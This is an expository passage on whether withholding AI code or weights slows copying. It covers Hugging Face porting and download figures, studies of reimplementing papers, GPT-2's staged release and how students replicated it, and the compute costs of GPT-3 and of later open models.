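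This works because the model file leaves certain choices open. For instance, it looks up the attention function by name, so an engine can supply its own faster one. The configuration can also state how to divide each matrix among several chips, so the network can run on a larger machine without being edited. Hugging Face writes that a model becomes available in these engines as soon as Transformers supports it. Cuenca (2026), in *Write Once, Run Everywhere with PyTorch Transformers*, presents immediate availability elsewhere as a goal, which is probably the safer description. Some programs need the model converted first. For example, llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, uses its own file format, GGUF.

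For well-known models, the port is now often ready before the public has the weights:

- OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, and Transformers supported it the same day. OpenAI added the model itself, and the library needed many new features to run it.
- Version 4.51 of the library came out on 5 April 2025, the day Meta released Llama 4, and supported it. The same version included Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Alibaba's engineers had contributed the code, and the company released the weights about three weeks later.
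- DeepSeek-V3 took longer. DeepSeek released the weights in December 2024, but Transformers had no built-in support for the model until version 4.51, more than three months later. Until then, people ran it with DeepSeek's own code or with engines such as SGLang.

The first two cases are poor evidence of how fast outsiders can work, because OpenAI and Alibaba knew their own architectures, had working code to compare against and could start whenever they liked. They did the work because they wanted people to use the models they were giving away. The BERT port is better evidence because Hugging Face hadn't developed the model, though it did have the weights and the original code. The DeepSeek case shows that support in one library can lag for months without preventing anyone from using the model.

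None of these developers was trying to hold something back, but the examples suggest that withholding the inference code would achieve little if the weights were released. A weights file lists the name and shape of every matrix, which reveals much of the architecture, and a competent engineer could try the likely options for the rest until the model produced sensible text. Withholding the weights would be more effective, because there would then be nothing to port.

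### What people download

In 2020, Wolf and colleagues counted 2,097 user-contributed models on the Hub. It now has more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are small web applications that often run a model. The current figures come from Hugging Face's fall 2026 report, as summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Users created about 2 million repositories (folders that each hold one model, dataset or Space) in the first ten months of 2026. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories.

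Most of these models have almost no users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. That is an average of about 2,600 downloads per model, but most models get far fewer. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures, reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Hugging Face data in which about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads.

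Small models also get most of the downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Hugging Face points out that encoders such as BERT remain very popular because search systems use them to turn texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since an automated system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a huge one once and serve it to a million customers. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat 3 million models as 3 million independent efforts.

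A large share of the repositories hold altered copies of other models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网科技. Some are fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose. Others are quantised, or stored with fewer bits per weight so that they fit on cheaper hardware. Researchers also rely on released weights. At the latest editions of three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML), three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones.

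Altered copies can be more popular than the originals. In late October 2026, *Models*, the public listing on Hugging Face's Hub, showed 117,000 downloads for a new version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 1.38 million for a quantised copy from another group. It also showed 2.18 million downloads for a quantised copy of Alibaba's image generator Qwen-Image that its uploader had labelled "uncensored", which usually means somebody has removed a model's safeguards.

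## How often people can rebuild a method from its paper

The case against withholding code depends on how well readers can rebuild a method from its paper. The fullest evidence about human readers comes from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019). Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162 (63.5%).

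### One programmer and 255 papers

The papers dated from 1984 to 2017. Raff first attempted them between 2012 and 2017, mostly to add methods to JSAT, a free machine learning library he was writing. He could use standard libraries, including PyTorch. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding, as well as papers by people he knew well.

A paper counted as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper reported a 700-fold speed-up, for example, he accepted a 300-fold one. As a last resort, he accepted scores within 10% of the published ones.

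He also recorded 26 features of each paper, ten of which had a statistically significant relationship with success. These are some of the clearest:

| Feature of the paper | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Needed one reading | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| Needed two or three readings | 70 of 78 | 90% |
| Needed four or five readings | 33 of 57 | 58% |
| Needed six or more readings | 14 of 75 | 19% |
| Gave its hyperparameters | 138 of 192 | 72% |
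| Did not give them | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Mainly empirical | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 | 37% |
| Ran on a desktop computer | 135 of 213 | 63% |
| Needed a consumer GPU | 24 of 29 | 83% |
| Needed a cluster | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the step size, that the researcher chooses and training doesn't change. The number of readings is how many times Raff had to go through the paper before he had a complete implementation to debug. It's the strongest predictor, but it's partly circular, because if he needed six readings, he was already struggling with the paper.

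Raff was less likely to reproduce papers with more equations per page and more likely to reproduce papers with more tables, perhaps because a table gives the reader an exact number to aim for. He reproduced 23 of the 57 papers that outlined their algorithm as a terse list of steps, but 58 of the 79 that had no outline. The year of publication made no significant difference. Neither did whether the authors had released their code, as expected, since Raff didn't look at it.

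Raff rebuilt the methods in 27 of 28 papers mainly about deep learning, which is his most relevant result for this subject. He suspects that PyTorch and TensorFlow raised his success rate on papers that needed a GPU. He did worst on the ten papers that needed a cluster, rebuilding none of them even though he had access to clusters. He suggests that the tools for spreading work over many machines were immature, or that the papers left out how the authors had organised that work. Ten papers is a small sample, but the result matters because today's largest models all need clusters.

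All of these figures describe one person's attempts. Raff chose papers that interested him, and some of the methods were so well known that he could consult lecture notes. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think 63.5% is probably too high for the field, because Raff worked in a fairly narrow area and got better at reimplementing papers as he went.

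### How long it took

Some of Raff's "failures" might have become successes with another month's work. In a follow-up, Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, therefore asked how long a paper holds out, using a method that medical statisticians apply to patients. The model is

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here λ is the rate at which a paper still unreproduced at time t is reproduced, λ₀ is a baseline rate common to all papers, the x's are the paper's features, and the β's are their estimated effects. A feature with exp(β) = 2 doubles the chance of success on any given day. The advantage of the method is that it also uses failed attempts, by treating a paper that Raff abandoned after 200 days as one that takes more than 200 days to reproduce.

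He could recover start and end dates for 90 of the 162 successes. These took a mean of 218.8 days and a median of 53.5. Most were quick, but a few took years, with the longest taking four and a half. He had no dates for the failures, so he assumed 218.8 days for each. Assuming 53.5 days instead gave similar results. Papers he could implement after one reading had a daily chance of success about 4.5 times the baseline, while those that needed six or more readings had about a quarter of the baseline chance.

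These are calendar days and include time Raff spent on his job and on other papers, so a full-time team should be faster. But the median leaves out the 93 papers he never reproduced. When an attempt to reproduce an ordinary paper succeeds, withholding the code seems to have delayed it by a few weeks to a few months.

Papers with released code took Raff less time to rebuild, even though he hadn't read the code. He suspects he tried harder when the authors seemed confident enough to publish their code.

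### The same algorithm in different code

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, has the best-documented cases of papers omitting important details. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three public implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, with the same hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205, averaged over five runs. On a hopping robot, two scored 2,674 and 2,828, and the other scored 1,303. The code differed in ways that the publications often didn't mention, such as the optimiser for one of the networks.

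In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then showed which details could matter by comparing TRPO with its successor, PPO. Both algorithms are designed to make successful actions more likely while keeping each update small, because a big change can ruin what the program has learned. PPO's central idea is clipping, which means that once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20% in these experiments), moving it further does not improve the training objective.

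OpenAI's standard PPO code also contained nine changes that the paper left out or barely described. They include:

- **Reward scaling** divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running total of past rewards, so that rewards stay at a similar size throughout training.
- **Observation normalisation** shifts and rescales what the program senses to have mean 0 and variance 1.
- **Orthogonal initialisation** replaces the default random starting weights with matrices whose rows or columns are at right angles, scaled differently in each layer.
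- **Learning-rate annealing** shrinks the step size as training proceeds.
- **Value clipping** limits how far the network's estimate of future reward can move from its previous estimate.
- **Gradient clipping** shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.5.

None of these is specific to PPO, so Engstrom and colleagues could remove them from PPO and add similar ones to TRPO. They trained at least 80 programs for each average score:

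| Simulated robot | TRPO | TRPO with extras | PPO without extras | PPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Walker2d, PPO without the extras was no better than TRPO, so its whole advantage over TRPO came from them. On Hopper, the extras accounted for 371 points of PPO's 470-point lead. On Humanoid, TRPO with extras scored highest. PPO with well-chosen extras but no clipping also outscored PPO with clipping alone.

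A reader who coded just PPO's central idea would have lost about 16% of the score on each robot. That loss is significant and hard to explain from the paper, but the program would still have learned to walk. Engstrom and colleagues found the extras by reading OpenAI's public code. Without it, outsiders would have had to find them by trial and error, which can take many experiments. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments on such choices and finds, surprisingly, that the program's initial spread of actions matters a good deal. Once researchers publish findings like these, though, later readers can look up the missing details.

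### Why attempts fail

An attempt to rebuild a method can fail because the paper omits a detail, the reader lacks a skill, or the original result was unreliable. A failure rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, which have different implications for withholding.

Missing detail is probably the most common reason attempts fail. Raff didn't log his reasons for failing, but he remembered unclear notation, omitted steps and small unstated settings that changed the result. Gundersen and colleagues did keep a log as they tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending up to 40 working hours on each. Twelve of the papers described the implementation ambiguously. Problems with data were more serious. In five cases the dataset online didn't match the one in the paper, and in four the paper didn't explain how the data was split for training and testing. The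 team reproduced none of the papers with either problem.

If only a detail is missing, the authors can usually supply it. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. A reply may also have encouraged him to keep going, so the information in the replies may not account for the whole difference.

An attempt can also fail because the reader lacks the necessary skill, in which case someone else could succeed with the same paper. Raff reproduced none of the six Bayesian papers and none of the four fairness papers he tried, and he warns that he isn't an expert in every field he attempted. He also remembered papers that gave a loss function without its gradient. He derived the gradient himself, and his results didn't match those in the papers. Modern frameworks compute the gradient automatically.

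Other results depended on luck or on a weak comparison. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups' average learning curves was statistically significant. A team that happened to publish the better five would have reported a score that careful readers might never match. Even a reproducible result can mean little if it was compared with weak alternatives. Raff cites a study of 18 neural recommendation methods in which the researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and better-tuned older methods beat six of those seven.

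The authors' code helps to tell these cases apart. If it reproduces the published score with new seeds and the reader's version doesn't, the reader has missed something. If it reproduces the score only with the original seed, the method doesn't work as well as the paper suggested. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false or badly flawed, so he at least would put few of his 93 failures in the second group.

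### More code, but less for training

Raff chose to work from papers' descriptions alone, but readers now have to do so less often. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of empirical papers that pointed to open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The conferences' reproducibility checklists don't seem to be the cause, since the rise began before they were introduced and didn't generally speed up afterwards. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they projected this from the success rates in Gundersen's 22 papers, without rerunning the experiments.

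Coakley and colleagues counted any link to code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, downloaded the linked repositories for papers at five conferences from 2021 to 2025 and checked what they contained. At the four conferences held in both 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with usable code for either training or testing stayed at about 48%, while the share with training code, which is more useful for rebuilding a model, fell from 45% to 40%. These changes are narrower than the marked fall in code release that they describe for 2025.

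Estimates of how many papers share code also depend on where people look. Salunkhe and colleagues included supplementary files in their search and found code for 77% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers they could verify. In the other count, the figure was 49% of that year's NeurIPS papers.

Reimplementation has also gained some status. A challenge that began at ICLR in 2018 is now an official track at NeurIPS, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). AI agents can now do some of the work, but the best of the four that Salunkhe and colleagues tested reproduced only 15% of papers without code. Their test did not include the strongest models of 2026.

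### How far the premise holds

Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that a company that withholds its code gains only a little time over its competitors if the paper is detailed enough to rebuild from, and that the paper has little scientific value if it isn't. PPO suggests that there is a wide range between these cases. Its paper was very useful, even though a reader who followed only the central idea would have ended up with a weaker program than OpenAI's.

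A skilled reader with months to spare can rebuild the method in an ordinary paper somewhat more often than not. The odds are worse with only a week. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced five of the 15 papers that came with data but no code, compared with six of the seven that came with both. Those samples are tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction. Raff's record suggests that people can nearly always rebuild the method from a clearly written deep learning paper that needs a single GPU.

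More than one team also tries to rebuild a famous result. If each team has a one-in-three chance and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of five teams succeeds is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Failures may be roughly independent when they come from lack of skill, but not when the paper omits a detail, because all five teams are missing the same one. The teams can still pool what they learn about it.

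Capable actors also don't need to match a published score. A model that scores 16% lower may be good enough for a company that wants a product or for someone who wants to misuse it.

On the other hand, the authors whose papers were tested in these studies were mostly trying to be understood. A developer practising publication restraint can deliberately leave out the hyperparameters or the data recipe and decline to answer questions. The closest case here is the 24 papers whose authors did not reply to Raff. He reproduced only one of them, though they were probably harder than average, since he often wrote to authors because something was unclear.

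## GPT-2, withheld in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue an opening line or two with a page of mostly coherent text. It was a larger version of the company's earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the weights and training data. The training text, called WebText, came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because it feared malicious use.

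### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI published a paper describing the method, along with a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training code, the training dataset (WebText) and the weights of the larger versions.

OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

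The decision was also partly symbolic. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's interview-based thesis, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who wanted publication norms to start changing before models became more dangerous. Staff had also noticed a Google post from January 2019 that listed writing realistic long articles among the possible uses of a related model, and they expected Google to publish as usual. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought OpenAI's caution was sensible and others called it a publicity stunt.

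In May, OpenAI settled on a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch what people did with each:

- **14 February:** 124 million weights.
- **May:** 355 million weights, with a large collection of the models' outputs and a sample of WebText.
- **20 August:** 774 million weights.
- **5 November:** the full 1.5 billion weights.

OpenAI's first posts gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. A few outside research groups could study the larger versions early, under contract. OpenAI based the release schedule partly on what others could already do, and released the May model after concluding that many groups could train something similar.

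### Connor Leahy's copy

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a copy with 1.5 billion weights. He planned to put it online on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Leahy writes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had never used a transformer or Google's TPUs before. The project took him about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. The final training run took about a week on a TPU cluster that Google lent him for free. He told Shevlane that the donated computing was worth about $43,000.

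Leahy had little trouble with the network itself, because OpenAI's text-generating code already defined it. He estimated that this code was about 80% of what he needed. He had to write the rest, which fed in the text and ran the training, and the paper left out much of what he wanted to know. He wasn't sure how OpenAI had changed the step size over time, or how it had used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. He guessed how it had joined separate web pages. He couldn't fit the model and the usual optimiser, Adam, into the TPUs' memory, so he used an optimiser that needed less. He also collected his own web pages from newer Reddit links.

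Leahy first thought his copy matched the original, but his scoring code had mistakes and he had let test data mix with training data. OpenAI helped him measure the model properly, and he published the resulting perplexities in his *Addendum*. Perplexity is exp(L), where L is the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as an even choice among 20 words, so lower is better.

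| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his copy wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest model, which was a twelfth of the size and already public. He could have used that model to check his network, but not his data or training settings. Rowan Zellers, who had just led a similar project, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right. Zellers thought Leahy had used too little data and probably missed some optimiser settings, and that another month and more money would have produced a far better model.

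Within a week of his announcement, Leahy decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. OpenAI staff had spent an hour telling him about disinformation, but he still planned to go ahead. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then persuaded him with a different argument. Shlegeris didn't think GPT-2 would do much harm, but he argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that its developers would need colleagues who respected a request for more time. Leahy didn't want to set a well-known precedent for refusing such a request. He also thought others could use his weak copy as a shortcut to a better one.

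*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post about the decision, drew the objection that the decision was purely symbolic, because a model worse than a public one posed no new risk. Leahy agreed that it was symbolic.

### OpenGPT-2 and OpenWebText

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published on 20 August, noted that nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, released one. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains how they built it.

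Gokaslan and Cohen had more to work with than Leahy. In late May, Zellers's team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had presented Grover, a model much like GPT-2 that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team followed OpenAI in withholding its largest model, but it published its training code. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted that code to GPT-2's training task and left the hyperparameters almost unchanged, so they started with tested settings for a model of the right size, whereas Leahy had had to guess.

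They rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's brief description:

1. They took links with more than three upvotes from a public archive of Reddit posts.
2. They dropped videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text, along with Wikipedia pages, which appear in several tests.
3. They extracted the text of each page and kept only English.
4. They compared the pages' five-word sequences and removed near-duplicates.
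5. They discarded anything shorter than 128 tokens.

They couldn't tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and OpenAI's researchers didn't answer their messages. The filters differed in at least one respect, because OpenAI's released sample of WebText included pages as short as 40 tokens. The difference seems to have mattered little. Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests, and Shevlane describes them as generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's and better than those of the 774-million-weight version.

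The students also released the dataset as OpenWebText. It attracted new interest once chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of one training run at about $50,000 in cloud computing. The students trained ten models with different data and settings, so the whole project used about $500,000 worth of computing, all of it donated. The first model was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that somebody willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000 if the first attempt worked.

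The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that two beginners had just copied it. They said an "overwhelming number" of people could do the same, and that withholding the model deprived defenders of the best tool for detecting its output. They overstated how many people could copy the model. They had Grover's code, and when they couldn't get what they needed through the website of Google's TPU lending programme, they found someone at Brown who knew the programme's head.

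The high cost of computing was supposed to slow copying down, but the companies that sold computing wanted people to train these models. Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team all trained on Google's cloud service. Leahy's first TPUs had too little memory, and he had practically given up when Google's staff asked him for feedback and then offered him a larger cluster. Gokaslan's explanation for Google's generosity is that such models were then much easier to train on TPUs than on Nvidia's chips, so every project that used TPUs advertised them. In August, Nvidia published code for training an 8.3-billion-weight model on its own chips, though it did not release the weights.

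### What OpenAI learned in the meantime

OpenAI and its partners used the delay to study the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* summarises their findings up to November. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions. The version with 355 million weights scored 6.07 out of 10, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI had released the 774-million version in August, so by this measure a model nearly as credible as the full one was already public.

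A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a detector used alone would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no working code or actual cases. This is only weak evidence that an immediate release would have been safe, because the public had the full-sized model for less than three months of the period this finding covers, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat.

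Many groups could have released a rival model earlier but chose not to. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the fears about fake news were exaggerated. In September, however, Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, and Zellers's team released the largest Grover, reasoning that it would do little harm now that similar models were public. OpenAI presented its November release as the last step of its original plan, but the senior staff member told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

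### From $43,000 to $73

In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy describes training a model that beats GPT-2 in about three hours on one machine with eight H100 chips. He compares the two runs as follows:

- **2019:** 32 TPUs × 168 hours × $8 an hour = about $43,000
- **January 2026:** 3.04 hours × about $24 an hour for the whole machine = about $73

The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy puts the fall at 2.5-fold a year, which compounds to about 610-fold over seven years. A later guide, Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, gives a time of 1.65 hours and a cost of $48.

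The 2019 figure is a reconstruction. Karpathy cites a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face model card for it, and the Brown students' $50,000 suggests it is about right. Both of his figures cover a single successful run and leave out the experiments before it.

Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed, so the savings can be divided only roughly. The hourly price of the equipment fell from $256 to $24, or about 11-fold, and the running time fell about 55-fold. The shorter time comes partly from faster chips and partly from improvements that outsiders can download: a faster attention kernel, PyTorch's compiler, a new optimiser called Muon, changes to the network, and FineWeb-edu, a dataset of filtered educational web pages.

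The 2026 model differs from GPT-2, but Karpathy counts it as equal because it scores higher on CORE, an average over 22 tests. Training on educational text may help a model with such tests more than it helps it write a convincing fake news story, the ability that worried OpenAI. The cost of that ability could therefore have fallen somewhat less than the cost of matching GPT-2 on CORE.

The rebuilds of 2019 were possible mainly because of donated computing, not falling costs. At 2.5-fold a year, the price of training would have roughly halved between February and November, and a student who couldn't afford $43,000 probably couldn't afford $22,000 either. Falling costs do mean that withholding the model could not have worked permanently, since almost any hobbyist can now pay for the training run.

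### What the delay achieved

The Brown students' model came out 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, a lead of a little over six months if a slightly weaker copy counts as comparable. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept a model of this quality from malicious actors for four to seven months. The range seems to depend on which competing model is counted. From late May, Zellers gave the largest Grover to researchers who emailed him, after little more than an internet search for their names, and CTRL came out in September.

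Groups that could build their own model lost less time to the delay. Zellers's team started Grover in April and finished it in late May. The delay could affect people who depended on others' releases, and they had to wait until August.

Withholding GPT-2 probably prevented little harm. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, writes in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse OpenAI listed did happen, but mostly much later and with far better models. OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled and well funded as itself, and there were few of those. Misuse spread once anyone could type a request into a simple website.

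Clark also suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because many wanted to prove the company wrong. Leahy's account supports this. He told Shevlane that the secrecy had made GPT-2 seem mysterious, and that it was "much cooler to do something scary".

The delay also hindered research. Most researchers got each version at the same time as everyone else, and Zellers thought this was the real danger, since they couldn't prepare defences against a model they couldn't study.

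OpenAI had more success in changing what other companies did. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly held back models or parts of them over the following year because of possible risks. In January 2020, Google withheld a chatbot's 2.6 billion weights. Shevlane couldn't interview the researchers involved, and fear of bad publicity may have influenced the companies as much as OpenAI's example did. Solaiman notes that staged release still had supporters in 2023 but can fail much faster than it did for GPT-2. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later.

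## GPT-3 and the remaining cost of compute and data

Two students matched GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI described its successor, GPT-3, in more detail, but for about two years nobody outside the big companies could download a model of that size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 in May. The model had 175 billion weights and could attempt a new task when given a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI sold access through an API and did not release the weights.

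### The network was the easy part

GPT-3 has GPT-2's architecture, except that every other attention layer looks only at nearby tokens. Its size follows almost entirely from the number of layers and their width d. Each layer has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in the attention step and 8d² in the two matrices after it:

- **GPT-2:** 12 × 48 × 1,600² ≈ 1.5 billion
- **GPT-3:** 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

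A programmer with a working GPT-2 could therefore define a model very close to GPT-3 by editing a few numbers. The volunteer project described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) kept its code simple by leaving out GPT-3's layers that attend only to nearby tokens.

Training the network is much harder than defining it. At 16 bytes per weight, training GPT-2 takes 24 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one large chip. Training GPT-3 takes 2,800 gigabytes, or at least 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100s.

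### What the training run costs

A simple formula gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass needs about four more, because it computes one set of derivatives for the weights and another for the layer's inputs. The formula ignores the work of comparing tokens with each other, which Brown and colleagues put at under 10% of the total for models like these. For GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens:

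6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Dividing the number of operations in a training run by a chip's speed gives the running time. Chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so no training run reaches their advertised speed, and the estimate also needs a utilisation rate.

| | A100 at a 2022 price | H100 at a recent price |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 989 |
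| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Chip-hours | 701,000 | 221,000 |
| Price per chip-hour | $3 | $2 |
| Cost | $2.1 million | $440,000 |

Training GPT-3 would take 80 years on one A100, or nine days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s like the one that trained Olmo 3. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of the H100 and would need about 97,000 GPU-hours, so it saves money over the H100 only if it rents for less than about $4.55 an hour.

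The 40% figure is fair for a skilled team. Black and colleagues sustained 117 trillion operations a second on each A100, 38% of the advertised speed. Less efficient runs can cost twice as much. The Korean company Naver trained an 82-billion-weight model on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days with 1,024 A100s. By the same formula, that is about 62 trillion useful operations a second per chip, or 20% of the advertised speed.

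### Two years of smaller models

| Date | Model and developer | Weights | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo, EleutherAI | 2.7 billion | Anyone |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α, Huawei | 13 billion | Anyone |
| June 2021 | GPT-J, EleutherAI | 6 billion | Anyone |
| September 2021 | HyperCLOVA, Naver | 82 billion | Nobody |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | 20 billion | Anyone |
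| May 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta | 175 billion | Approved researchers |
| July 2022 | BLOOM, BigScience | 176 billion | Anyone |

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for hobbyists. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, still had access to Google's TPUs from his attempt to copy GPT-2. EleutherAI (2021) describes months of trouble with an obscure TensorFlow library. The group regarded its first models as practice and left them on a hard drive for months. Once released, the models were far more popular than the group had expected.

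In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised the group enough free GPUs for a model of GPT-3's size. In return, it wanted public thanks, published weights and a smaller distilled version. By July the volunteers had code that could scale to 175 billion weights, but a global chip shortage had delayed the GPUs. While they waited, they used spare TPUs and new JAX code to train GPT-J, which performed about as well as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3.

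When the GPUs arrived, the group trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 A100s. At the speed it achieved, training GPT-3 on those chips would have taken about 325 uninterrupted days. So although the volunteers had solved most of the programming problem within 14 months of OpenAI's paper, they still could not reproduce the model. EleutherAI also recalls spending two weeks tuning the connections between servers and dealing with crashes that happened because people forgot to move saved snapshots off a full disk.

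OpenAI's published settings saved the group much work. The group could not afford to test step sizes at full scale, so it chose a value between those OpenAI had used for its 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. Black and colleagues give this value as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which is outside that range and almost certainly a typo for 0.97 × 10⁻⁴. Anyone who copied the number from the paper would train with a tenth of the intended step size, though they could check it against the released code.

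Naver had the hardware that EleutherAI lacked. Kim, Kim and colleagues used GPT-3's architecture for HyperCLOVA and chose several settings by interpolating between OpenAI's values (*What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, 2021). Naver built a product on the model but did not release its weights. The survey *Transformer-based Korean Pretrained Language Models* (December 2021) lists a model with 6 billion weights as the largest Korean model that the public could download.

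### Meta's logbook

Meta set out to copy GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues describe the attempt in *OPT* (2022). They took most of their settings from Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper and trained on 992 A100 GPUs for about two months. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced the release on 3 May. Anyone could get the code, and approved researchers could get the largest model's weights under a non-commercial licence.

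Meta also released the engineers' 114-page logbook. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that more than 70 others happened automatically. The engineers took more than 100 servers out of use. After a failure, they tested the machines, removed any suspect ones and resumed from the last snapshot, losing whatever the model had learned since.

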